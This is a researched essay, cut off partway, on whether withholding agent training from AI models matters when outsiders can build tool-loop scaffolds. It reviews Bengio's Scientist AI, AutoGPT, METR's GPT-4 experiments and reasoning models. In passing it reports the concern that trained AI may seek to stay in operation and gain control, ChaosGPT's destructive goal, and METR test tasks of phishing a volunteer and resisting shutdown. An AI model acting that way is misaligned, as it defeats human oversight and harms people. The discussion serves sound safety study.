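# Can developers withhold agency from AI models that outsiders can wrap in tool loops?

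## The proposal to withhold agency and the objection to it

Agency is an AI system's ability to plan and carry out a task of many steps with little human direction. A system that could run a software project for a week has much more agency than one that looks up a single fact and reports it. On their own, the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT have almost no agency, because they take in a text, produce a continuation, and stop.

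Developers can turn a model into an AI agent in two ways. One is agent training, which means training the model on multi-step tasks with tools so that it acts better over long runs. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The other is to leave the model as it is and build a scaffold (also called a harness) around it, which is a program that runs the actions the model chooses, gives it the results and calls it again. Current commercial agents combine the two.

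Some researchers want developers to leave out agent training, so that AI reasons well but never learns to pursue long tasks on its own. The standard objection is that outsiders, meaning people other than the developer who build on the model, will add the missing agency with their own scaffold. The strength of this objection depends on how well a scaffold can replace agent training, whether the resulting agent poses the same dangers, and on what terms outsiders can access the model.

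### How a tool loop makes an agent

Suppose someone wants to find the last train from Leeds to York on Sunday and add it to their calendar. A language model alone can answer only from its training data, which will not include this Sunday's timetable. With a scaffold, the errand might go like this.

1. The program sends the model a text that contains the request, a description of two tools (a timetable search and a calendar) and the format for naming them. The model's output is one line that names the timetable search, with "Leeds, York, Sunday" as the input.
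2. The program recognises the line, runs the search and adds the result to the end of the text: a bus at 22:40, which replaces the train because of engineering work. It sends the whole text back to the model.
3. The user asked for a train. The model's next output is a second search, for departures before the engineering work begins, and the program returns a train at 21:12.
4. The model names the calendar tool and gives the time. The calendar returns an error, because the entry lacks a date. On the next call the model outputs the entry again with the date, and the calendar accepts it.
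5. The model outputs an ordinary sentence that reports the train and mentions the later bus. Since the sentence names no tool, the program stops and shows it to the user.

In a tool loop, the model names an action, a program executes it and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. A programmer can write a basic version in an afternoon.

The scaffold supplied both the tools and the memory. A model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so step 2 affected the output in step 4 only because the program sent the whole text again. On longer jobs, when the text outgrows what the model can take in at once, scaffolds save notes to files or replace old passages with summaries. The scaffold also supplied the repetition, without which the model would have stopped after naming its first search. The goal is in the opening lines of the text. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini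 similarly describe "language agents" as systems that repeatedly call a language model in pursuit of goals stored in ordinary, readable language.

The rest has to come from the model, including the judgement that a bus is not a train and the repair of the calendar entry. Most capable models manage this on a short errand, but long runs are much harder. If a model takes the right action 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish five steps in 77% of attempts and fifty steps in 8%. At 99% per step, it will finish fifty steps in about 60% of attempts. Real agents recover from some mistakes, so these figures are too low, but small differences in reliability and recovery still become large differences over long tasks. Agent training works on both. A scaffold can make up part of the difference, for instance by running a test after every change or by having a second copy of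 the model check each step.

### The case for leaving agency out

The best-known advocate of non-agentic AI is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of deep learning. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) he describes how companies now train their strongest models. They start with pretraining, in which the model learns to imitate human writing, and then use three kinds of reinforcement learning to train it to reason, to act with tools, and to behave in ways that human raters approve of. Reasoning training produces a reasoning model, which works through a long chain of thought before it answers. Agent training, which teaches the model to act with tools, is separate, and a developer could in principle leave it out.

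Bengio wants something different because trial-and-error training makes a system behave as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to get there. Staying in operation and gaining control over one's surroundings help with almost any goal, so he expects these tendencies to appear without anyone asking for them. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he had also pointed to the speed of the trend, citing work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR measured the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months over five years. Bengio called planning over long tasks the widest remaining gap between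 the best models and people.

His alternative is "Scientist AI". Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars": affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a drive towards one outcome over another) and intelligence (knowledge and the ability to reason from it). They claim that an AI needs all three to threaten human control, so removing any one would remove most of that threat. Scientist AI has intelligence but no goals. For safety, it also has almost no affordances, since it only computes how probable an answer is.

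*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops this proposal for the system's core, the predictor. The predictor takes a statement *y* and a context *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an estimate of how probable *y* is given *x* and the training data. The design tries to keep goals out of the predictor in two ways. First, the training data mostly records human text as "this person wrote X" instead of as X, so that the predictor learns to explain people's aims without copying them. Second, nothing in training may depend on what the system's answers bring about in the world. Agent training breaks this rule because it rewards a model for the effects of its actions.

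Bengio and colleagues then prove, under stated assumptions, that the probability of training ending in a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. They sort all possible predictors into groups by how far each falls short of the training target. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof does not show that *C* and *R* are small. They argue separately that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are rare among predictors picked at random, and training does not push predictors towards such errors.

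Scientist AI still needs to act sometimes, if only to run a search. The 2026 design handles this with a scaffold written in code that people can audit, and uses the predictor as a guardrail on it. When the predictor estimates that releasing an answer would raise the risk of harm past a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. The design excludes agency inside the model's parameters, where nobody can easily read it. The bound covers only the predictor, not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the Montréal nonprofit where Bengio directs the science, lists agentic extensions as current research.

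Nadav Brandes made a less technical plea in *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, posted in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He wants companies to stay with language modelling plus the light reinforcement learning that makes a model helpful, and to avoid what he calls open-ended reinforcement learning, which raises a model's abilities by rewarding it for solving hard problems. He argues that a model that only predicts human text is under little pressure to exceed human abilities and none to plan ahead. Training that rewards final results, in his view, encourages planning, along with any chain of thought that ends in the right answer, whether or not it honestly records how the model got there.

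This is stricter than refusing to do agent training, because it would rule out reasoning models as well. Brandes does think reinforcement learning on real-world tasks is far more dangerous than reinforcement learning on mathematics. One commenter disagreed with him and would rather have, at any given level of ability, a weaker text generator with more reinforcement learning and scaffolding on top, since more of the work would then happen in readable text. Brandes replied that nobody should treat the level of ability as given, because the first priority is to stay below a dangerous level.

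He does not object to scaffolds. His earlier post, *Language Models are a Potentially Safe Path to Human-Level AGI* (April 2023), recommended chaining calls to existing models as the least dangerous way to develop more capable AI.

### The objection, premise by premise

A commenter named Seth raised the objection in the first reply to Brandes's plea. Seth agreed that it would be far safer not to make agents, but argued that a smart enough model, together with a short prompt to keep pursuing some goal with the available tools, "ensures that they will be turned into agents". Seth added that people want a system that does their work and will build one illegally or from another country if they must. Bengio and colleagues conceded much of this in their 2025 paper. They wrote that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying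 out the answers with an external scaffold, and feeding back the results. They noted that someone might even do this by accident.

Written out in full, the objection runs:

1. Outsiders can turn a strong reasoner into an agent without changing the model.
2. They have access to strong reasoners and a motive to do it.
3. They need little money or skill.
4. The agent they end up with is as capable, and as risky, as one whose developer trained it to act.
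5. So a developer who withholds agent training gains nothing.

Both sides accept a weak form of premise 1, since Bengio and colleagues say that a scaffold can put even a raw language model to goal-directed use. They disagree about how much agency the scaffold yields. The early evidence comes from AutoGPT, a 2023 program that put GPT-4 in a loop, and from METR's tests of GPT-4 agents. Reasoning models that developers released without agent training are a cleaner test, because they reasoned well but had not been trained to act.

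There is little doubt about the motive in premise 2. Within a day of AutoGPT's release, somebody had instructed it to cause as much destruction as it could. Outsiders' access depends on how a developer releases a model. With API access, they use the model through the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor, limit or end that use. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the parameters (weights), and the developer cannot recall them. The remedy that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 therefore depends heavily on how the model is released. They would have a second instance of Scientist AI screen each question and answer and block those it rates too dangerous, and they would add legal and security measures. That can work on a developer's own server. Where the weights are public, as Bengio said in his 2025 talk, a user can delete the lines of code that hold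 the safety conditions. Anthropic's 2026 rules on outside scaffolds and the restricted releases of the same year are the main evidence on whether developers can make premise 2 false for their own models.

Brandes accepted premise 3 in 2023. He wrote that very few companies could train a leading model, while anybody could chain calls to one, and only an international ban would stop them. He therefore favored concentrating on training, where a handful of companies might agree to hold back. But a good scaffold takes much more work than a bare loop. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, also takes a different amount of work. It lets outsiders do some agent training of their own if the model is open-weight or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. Evidence on how much work is needed comes from coding and security scaffolds that outsiders have built, and from open-weight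 models that they have retrained.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which makes two claims. The claim about capability can be measured, but only with careful elicitation, the effort testers spend to get the best performance out of a model. Too little effort on the untrained model makes agent training look more necessary than it is, and too little on the trained model makes it look less necessary. A fair test compares the same model with and without agent training, each in a minimal scaffold and in the best available one. In an invented example, the untrained model completes 20% of tasks in the minimal scaffold and 35% in the best, while the trained model completes 50% and 60%. The best scaffold adds 15 points to the untrained model's score, half of the 30 that training adds in the minimal scaffold. An outsider using the untrained model in the best scaffold is still 25 points behind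 a developer who has both the training and the scaffold.

Brandes disagrees with the objectors about risk. He thinks an agent made from a plain language model and a loop is safer than one that learned to plan in training, because its plans stay in text that people can read. Bengio and colleagues are more guarded, and warn that asking even a goalless system for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking. Safety and capability are separate questions, and the objection requires scaffolded agents to be both as capable as agents trained to plan and no safer.

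Even then, step 5 is stronger than the premises allow. It treats withholding as a way to keep agents out of other people's hands, but Bengio and colleagues mainly want to prevent accidents in which the model itself has acquired goals that nobody chose, and they say that preventing misuse takes further measures. An outsider's loop puts a goal in the prompt, where the loop's owner can see it, and doesn't change the model's parameters. And if a scaffold replaces only part of agent training, withholding leaves outsiders with weaker agents than they would otherwise have had. The benefit depends on how large the missing part is and how long it stays missing, so the four cells matter more to the argument than the fact that loops work.

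### The agency overhang

Another argument, from a 2023 LessWrong post, is that a model with strong reasoning and little agency is itself a hazard. The post observed that GPT-4 already outperformed people on many tasks that take a person a few moments, but could hardly carry out a plan with many steps. It called this gap an "agency overhang" and predicted that someone would eventually close it, either by finding the right training method or by writing a good enough scaffold. This could happen over weeks or months, or suddenly during a single training run. The post warned that, with either method, people used to capable but passive systems would be faced with active ones that nobody had yet studied.

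The author argues that scaffolds made this worse in two ways. Programmers were writing them to work with any model, so each stronger model would work with existing scaffolds immediately, and a company that tested its new model without a scaffold would miss what the model could do with one. A model that was good at programming might also improve its own scaffold, which takes far less computing power than training a new model.

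The author rejected outright the idea of building agents early to keep the gap small. The proposed remedy was to stop training more powerful models, since every gain in raw ability widens the gap. Researchers would meanwhile study agents slowly, starting with systems as weak as GPT-3 and moving to stronger ones only once they understood how goals form in them. AI companies would also prevent outsiders from fine-tuning models for agency, and would not run such experiments themselves until their own safety practices were good enough. Companies can enforce the ban on fine-tuning for models behind an API, but nobody can enforce it for open-weight models.

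The companies did the opposite, training larger models and training them to act. The overhang argument still bears on the proposal to withhold agency, because it is an argument for limiting both model size and agency, and the proposal limits only agency. Scientist AI is supposed to grow more intelligent without limit, and Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer as its computing power increases. If the overhang argument is right, that growth also increases the potential harm each time somebody else puts the predictor in a loop without the guardrail.

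## AutoGPT and METR's tests of GPT-4 agents

Outsiders built agents on GPT-4 within three weeks of its release. OpenAI launched the model as a chat assistant on 14 March 2023. On 28 March Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, posted a design for an agent that ran on it, and soon afterwards he published a shorter version called BabyAGI. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small software company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT (now written AutoGPT) to GitHub. Both programs called GPT-4 through OpenAI's API without changing the model. Nakajima was mainly an investor and new to GitHub, as Kahn reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (2023).

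### How the two loops worked

BabyAGI keeps a to-do list. The user writes an objective and a first task, and in his notes on *babyagi* (2023) Nakajima sets out the rest as an endless loop:

1. The program takes the first task off the list and sends it to the model together with the objective.
2. It saves the model's answer in a database, so that later calls can draw on it.
3. It sends the model the objective, the latest answer and the current list, and the model returns new tasks.
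4. It calls the model once more to put the list in order of priority, then goes back to the start.

All of this took 105 lines of code. Herd (2023) reported in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that the work took about three days and that GPT-4 wrote the code.

The original BabyAGI had no tools, so it could only write text about each task. If a task was to phone a supplier, it would write a paragraph about phoning one and store it in a database. LangChain is a popular toolkit for linking model calls together, and its documentation page *BabyAGI* includes a run without tools, which produces a list of tasks and no concrete results. Other developers, including LangChain's, soon wrote versions that could act on the internet.

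AutoGPT was a tool loop from the start. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces one step from an agent assigned to build websites with the programming framework Vue. At each step the model had to write its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and a command. Here the thought was to check for a newer version of Vue, the criticism was "None", and the command was a Google search for the latest release. The program then paused for the user, who could type "y" to approve the command, or approve a number of commands in advance and let the agent run unsupervised. Other commands could read and write files, run code, generate images and manage the agent's memory.

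Both programs needed a memory outside the model because the standard GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, or roughly 6,000 English words. A long run soon exceeds that. AutoGPT therefore saved old steps in a database searchable by similarity of meaning and pasted the closest matches into the next prompt.

### What users achieved

In seven days, AutoGPT collected 44,000 GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects. By November 2026 it had 187,900, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*. OpenClaw, another open-source scaffold, caught on similarly that year. Stars measure interest better than use. One reader of Herd's post, after skimming AutoGPT's GitHub page, thought the vast majority of people there were stuck on technical problems.

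Those who got it running found uses for it. Kahn reported that people had posted videos of BabyAGI finding sales leads for a business, and that others had used AutoGPT to research products and prepare for podcasts. Several people had got versions of the programs to write, test and debug software. Users chose which runs to share, so we can't tell from these reports how often a run succeeded.

Other accounts were less positive. After several days with both programs, another of Herd's readers was surprised at how hard it was to get useful multi-step work out of them. The agents went off track even on jobs that looked easy for a language model, such as writing a series of blog posts from a list. The reader had underestimated how much they relied, in ordinary chats, on correcting the model or asking it to try again. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, set an agent to do market research on waterproof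 shoes, and it started researching shoelaces instead. He told Fast Company Middle East, for *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, that agents could not tell when they were repeating themselves. Xiao collected reports of AutoGPT still looping after a whole night. ChaosGPT, a run that someone had set up to destroy humanity, wandered around its goal without getting closer to it.

The memory probably made some of this worse. One of Herd's readers found that AutoGPT could add up to 2,500 tokens of old text from its database to the prompt, under the heading "Permanent memory". If the database search returned the wrong passages, they could crowd out the original instructions. The developers later reworded the heading to present the passages as past events, which this reader thought might help somewhat.

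Failed runs also cost money. GPT-4 charged 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and 6 cents per 1,000 tokens of output. Xiao assumed that every step filled the 8,000-token window, with 80% of it input:

- 6,400 input tokens cost $0.192.
- 1,600 output tokens cost $0.096.
- One step therefore costs $0.288, and a small task of 50 steps costs $14.40.

This is close to the maximum, since early steps do not fill the context window. But users pay as much for a run that gets stuck in a loop as for one that produces an answer. Xiao also pointed out that AutoGPT could not save a successful chain of steps for reuse, so someone who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay it again for a Thanksgiving one.

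### Whether the model or the scaffold was at fault

Herd expected scaffolds to improve quickly and to add a great deal to GPT-4, because people had built the first ones in days. His readers disagreed about what the early failures meant. One took them as evidence against the whole approach, arguing that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to find its way through a long task, a crude loop should be enough to bring it out, so a more refined loop would probably not help much. Another thought AutoGPT was simply badly designed. This reader had spent a lot of time running Dungeons & Dragons games in ChatGPT and had found that some ways of trimming and summarising the conversation worked far better than others.

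One way to test this is to keep the scaffold and change the model. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) ran AutoGPT with several models on two sets of tasks. In WebShop, the agent has to buy a product that matches a description, including options and price, from a simulated shop with 1.18 million items copied from Amazon. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

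| Model inside AutoGPT | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude (2023) | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna (open-weight) | 0% | 0% |

On WebShop, GPT-4 made twelve purchases and GPT-3.5 made six, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The gap on ALFWorld is much clearer, at about six to one. Vicuna failed on WebShop because it could not produce answers in the format the program needed, so the loop had nothing to run.

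The results only partly support the reader who blamed the model, because details of the scaffold evidently mattered too. Yang and colleagues also found that AutoGPT did poorly when they only described the tools, and much better when they added one to three worked examples. When they fed GPT-4 suggestions from a small model trained on WebShop, its score there rose from 24% to 32%.

The ALFWorld result matters for the objection because it means that an outsider with a working loop gets a much better agent as soon as a better model comes out, as the argument about an agency overhang predicted. We cannot tell from this result which part of GPT-4's development made it better. GPT-4 was larger than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had also trained it further after pretraining. Separating the two effects required running the same model with and without the further training.

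### METR's experiment of March 2024

METR had already built GPT-4 agents of its own. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) ran GPT-4 and Claude in tool loops on twelve tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a volunteer's university login with a phishing email. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but did not overcome the difficulties they met.

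The phishing run is an example of an agent losing context. GPT-4 delegated the research on the volunteer, a Harvard student, to a second copy of itself that began with an empty context. It didn't tell the copy that the volunteer was at Harvard. The copy researched someone else with the same name, and the phishing email used that person's details. The run took more than a hundred actions across over a dozen subtasks.

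In March 2024 METR published a more controlled comparison. METR wanted to estimate roughly how large a safety margin developers should leave when they test a model before release, since other people, including anyone who steals the weights, could make the model more dangerous afterwards.

It used three versions of GPT-4. The base model had only gone through pretraining, so it continued text and did little else. The releases of March and June 2023 had also gone through post-training, the further training that turned the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. OpenAI has not published the details. METR built four scaffolds, which roughly followed its own progress over the previous year:

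- The basic scaffold gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands in Bash and Python. It picked out the commands from the model's plain text.
- The chat scaffold worked through the message format and tool-calling syntax that OpenAI supplied for its released models.
- The "all tools" scaffold added tools for editing files, browsing the web, viewing images and structured reasoning. It also had better prompts and fewer ways to break.
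- The most elaborate scaffold kept these tools and had the model propose eight possible actions at every step. A reward model, which METR had fine-tuned from the same GPT model on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose among the eight.

METR ran all three versions of GPT-4 in the basic scaffold, but only the June version in the other scaffolds. It ran a parallel series with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model at the time.

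The test had 195 tasks in twelve families. Agents had to repair faulty servers, build small web services to a specification, and keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. They also had to answer hard science questions using the web and make rough numerical estimates. Question answering and reasoning made up 61% of the final score by weight, and coding and computer systems made up 36%, so tasks that need less agency counted for more. METR had not used any of the tasks while developing its agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which was meant to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Scores had levelled off by then, so a higher limit would probably not have changed them much.

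In the basic scaffold, the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points) and the June version, which had OpenAI's post-training, on 30% (±6 points). The scaffold was the same for both, except that its prompt was adjusted for the base model. METR judged the gain from post-training comparable to that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold. METR's own improvements then raised the June version's success rate from 30% to 38% (±6 points), but the difference was not statistically significant.

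AutoGPT and an agent built with LangChain did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. METR had adapted an August 2023 release of AutoGPT to its test system. It had also added its own code to the LangChain agent to shorten long outputs and stop stuck commands, without which the agent did very badly. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident.

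These results settle part of the disagreement among Herd's readers. AutoGPT was a poor scaffold, since GPT-4 did better in a much simpler one. But better scaffolds did not make GPT-4 a much more capable agent, despite what METR described as nontrivial effort. On this evidence, GPT-4's weakness on long runs came mostly from the model.

METR listed reasons why the gaps might be too large or too small. They might be too large because, for some task families, METR had first run a newer agent on a few tasks and kept the family only if that agent succeeded at least once. This filter favours tasks on which agents of this strength differ. The gaps might be too small because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered a limited form of training, and had left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. The tasks also had little to do with dangerous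 abilities, where OpenAI might have left easier gains untouched.

### The four-cell comparison

METR's experiment is an early attempt, although an incomplete one, at the test that the objection calls for, the four-cell comparison of a model with and without agent training in a minimal and in the best scaffold. The share of training's gain that scaffolding replaces is:

**share replaced = (untrained model in best scaffold − untrained model in minimal scaffold) ÷ (trained model in minimal scaffold − untrained model in minimal scaffold)**

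The numerator is the gain an outsider can get by scaffolding the untrained model, and the denominator is the gain from training when the scaffold stays minimal. A share of 1 means that an outsider with a good scaffold can match the trained model in a minimal one. The fourth cell, the trained model in the best scaffold, shows how far ahead a developer with both the training and the scaffold would still be.

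METR's results for GPT-4 fill three cells:

| | Basic scaffold | Most elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | no result |
| June 2023 release | 30% | 38% |

The denominator is 30 − 5 = 25 points. The numerator is unknown because METR never ran the base model in its better scaffolds. METR only spent a day or two improving that model's prompt with worked examples of how an agent behaves, and the 5% already includes that effort. It called the base model's performance poor and thought more work would probably raise it and shrink the gap.

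The missing figure matters because each point that a better scaffold added to the base model would replace another 4% of the gain from post-training. If the base model gained 8 points, as the June version did, the scaffold would replace 8 ÷ 25, or about a third, of the post-training gain. If the base model reached 30%, the scaffold would replace all of it, and the objection would look very strong. If the base model stayed near 5%, the scaffold would replace almost none of it.

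It is hard to guess which of these is nearest. Some of a base model's failures look easy to fix. It has not learned to answer in a fixed format, but a scaffold could reject badly formed commands and ask again, or sample many continuations and keep the best. That might produce quick gains that were not available for the June version, which could already follow the format. But three of METR's scaffolds relied on abilities that post-training provides, such as using OpenAI's tool-calling syntax. The base model would have needed its own scaffold, and perhaps could not have made much use of the extra tools.

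METR's comparison also varied more than the proposal would withhold. OpenAI's post-training covered instruction-following and conversation, and METR described it as including some fine-tuning for basic agency. Brandes accepts the light reinforcement learning that makes a model helpful, so he would probably have allowed most of what separates the base model from the June release. The 25 points are therefore a poor estimate of what a developer gives up by leaving out agent training alone. They are more relevant to a system like Scientist AI, whose predictor never gets the training that turns a model into an assistant.

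The best scaffold also depended on training, since its reward model was a fine-tuned copy of GPT. To build it, an outsider would need thousands of human ratings and either open weights or a developer willing to sell fine-tuning. METR's 38% is what a skilled team could do with those resources, and an outsider who could only write code around the model might do worse.

### Compute-equivalent gain

A few months before METR's experiment, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) came to what looks like the opposite conclusion about outsiders. Their review, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorts techniques for improving a model after its initial training into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. They ran no experiments of their own and worked from figures in other people's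 published papers.

Because the papers used different tests, the review needed a common unit. It uses the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training it) to get the same improvement without the technique. There are four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
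2. Measure the performance *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would bring a model up to *p*\* without the technique.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′* ÷ *C*.

Their example of an agent scaffold is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), in which a model tries several actions, receives feedback, reflects on its failures and continues from the most promising branch. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in this scaffold scored higher than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates were about 2 × 10²⁴ operations for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. By these estimates, *C′*, the compute needed to train an unaided model that matches the scaffolded GPT-3.5, must be more than ten times *C*, the compute used to train GPT-3.5. The gain is given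 only as "over 10" because no unaided model in the comparison matched the scaffolded one.

The scaffold needed no further training, but it used about 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times as much compute as a single answer, because it tried five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option.

A simpler technique for choosing among solutions did better still. A model wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a copy trained to recognise correct solutions picked one. This let a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion that was trained only to write solutions. The gain was over 26, and the copy's extra training took about 0.05% of the compute of the original training.

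Epoch AI, a research organisation that worked on the review, reported in its summary that some of the techniques gave improvements worth 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the training cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. One percent of that is $500,000, and the cheapest fine-tuning in the review, at under 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000. These sums leave out labour costs, which can be large, but they support the premise that outsiders need far less money than developers. The review concluded that many more people could improve a leading model than could train one.

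METR's 8 points look small next to this. A rough comparison is possible if a score rises by the same amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, as Davidson and colleagues assume for several of their estimates. METR found that moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added about as much as OpenAI's post-training, or 25 points. If GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8 points are equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(8/25), or about 2. This figure is crude, since it is based on only two models and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute they used, but it is well short of 5 to 20.

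Both findings can hold, mainly because they use different baselines. LATS got its gain of over 10 against a model that simply answered the question, with no loop. METR measured its 8 points against a working tool loop around a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so its starting score of 30% already included some of what the review counts as improvement. The review also counts fine-tuning by the developer. It gives the method that turned GPT-3 into an instruction-following assistant a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other tests. In METR's experiment, most of the improvement likewise came from the developer's post-training.

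How much a technique helps also depends on the task. A model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a translation system, for instance, got a gain of over 20 on mathematics but no significant improvement in translation. Each result in the review comes from a test that the technique's inventors picked, whereas METR's tasks were more varied and gave the agent one chance to submit its work. METR considered LATS but left it out because it assumes that an agent can submit several times and get feedback on each attempt. Scaffolds that search through many attempts should do best where a program can easily check the result, as with code that has to pass a test, and help less when the first attempt counts, as with an email to a stranger.

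The measure is weakest on the tasks that matter most to the objection. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for AutoGPT or for most of the agents they reviewed, because a bare language model cannot do the tasks at all. No amount of training compute would let it synthesise a chemical with laboratory equipment, for example, so there is no *C′* to estimate. Even a model with agent training needs a scaffold for such tasks, so the need for one does not show how much of that training a scaffold can replace.

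Both studies are dated. The June 2023 GPT-4, which represents the trained model in METR's results, came before developers trained their models extensively on multi-step tasks with reinforcement learning. The review used GPT-3.5 and older models, and the gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning was smaller when Davidson and colleagues recalculated it on more recent models. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues returned to the review's question in 2026 with newer models and found that the same scaffold could help one model and hinder another. METR's later work still gives little support to the idea that a cleverer scaffold is a large advantage by itself, since *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither company's specialised scaffold outperformed METR's default ones. Nobody can now fill the empty cell for GPT-4 through OpenAI's API, because OpenAI removed the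 model from it in October 2026.

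## Reasoning models released without agent training

Two later models come closer to what the proposal describes than METR's GPT-4 base model did. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Both were reasoning models, among the strongest of their time at mathematics and programming, and unlike the base model, they could follow instructions. R1 is open-weight, but o1-preview is not. Neither could call tools through its developer's API at launch.

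### How much agent training they had

DeepSeek published its method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from the pretrained model beneath DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. The program gave each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ, one part for being correct and an equal part for using the required format. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

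***A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)**

If all 16 answers have the right format, 4 of them are correct, and a correct answer earns one extra point, then each correct answer has an *A* of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. In the first version of the model, this raised the share of correct answers on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Further rounds of training made R1 readable, helpful and less likely to give harmful answers.

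In this procedure, each attempt is a single piece of text, and the checker runs only when the text is finished. The model therefore never takes an action, sees the result and chooses again. Guo and colleagues report that, as a result, R1 cannot use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it improved little on V3 at software engineering. They had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because its tests take so long. They considered the lack of tool use easy to fix and expected the next version to address it. R1 did get some practice on realistic code, because one round of training included code engineering examples.

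Much less is public about o1-preview's training. In *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*, OpenAI (2024) says it trained the model to spend more time thinking, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. OpenAI does not say in the post whether the training involved tools, so o1-preview may have had some agent training. That possibility makes it a weaker test of the proposal than R1.

According to the post, o1-preview's API launched without function calling, which lets a programmer register tools that the model can request in a fixed format. One programmer who tried to use it got an error message, according to the forum thread *When o1, o1-preview, or o1-mini supports tools?*. The restriction may have been temporary, because OpenAI's later reference page, *o1 Preview*, lists function calling as supported. DeepSeek's API guide for its reasoning model also listed function calling as unsupported.

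Developers could still build tool loops around these models, because a scaffold can extract commands from ordinary text, as METR's basic scaffold had done with GPT-4. In December 2024, *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that developers had used o1-preview to build agentic applications for customer support, supply chains and financial forecasting.

### o1-preview in a scaffold for machine learning contests

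OpenAI's researchers also wrapped the model themselves. In *MLE-bench*, Chan and colleagues (2024) collected 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning model for a given dataset. They ran several models in AIDE, a scaffold built for such contests, which prompts the model to write a program, runs it, and then has the model repair or improve the most promising attempts.

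With the same AIDE scaffold, o1-preview earned a medal in 16.9% of the competitions, against 8.7% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model at the time. The stronger reasoner was therefore a much better agent here. But GPT-4o reached 17.0% when it had six attempts at each competition, so an outsider could have matched o1-preview by running the cheaper model more often, if they could tell which attempt was best.

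*AIDE* (2025) reports that, on an easier subset of the competitions, o1-preview did significantly better on every measure with the scaffold than without it. This large gain required no change to the model, but Kaggle contests suit a scaffold that searches through many attempts, since each attempt produces a score.

### R1 in METR's loop

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) reports tests of the two models on 76 messier tasks in areas such as hacking, software engineering and AI research. The tasks took human experts from five minutes to eight hours, and all of them required the agent to work at a command line and respond to the output.

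METR used a scaffold called Triframe. At each step:

1. The model writes a plan.
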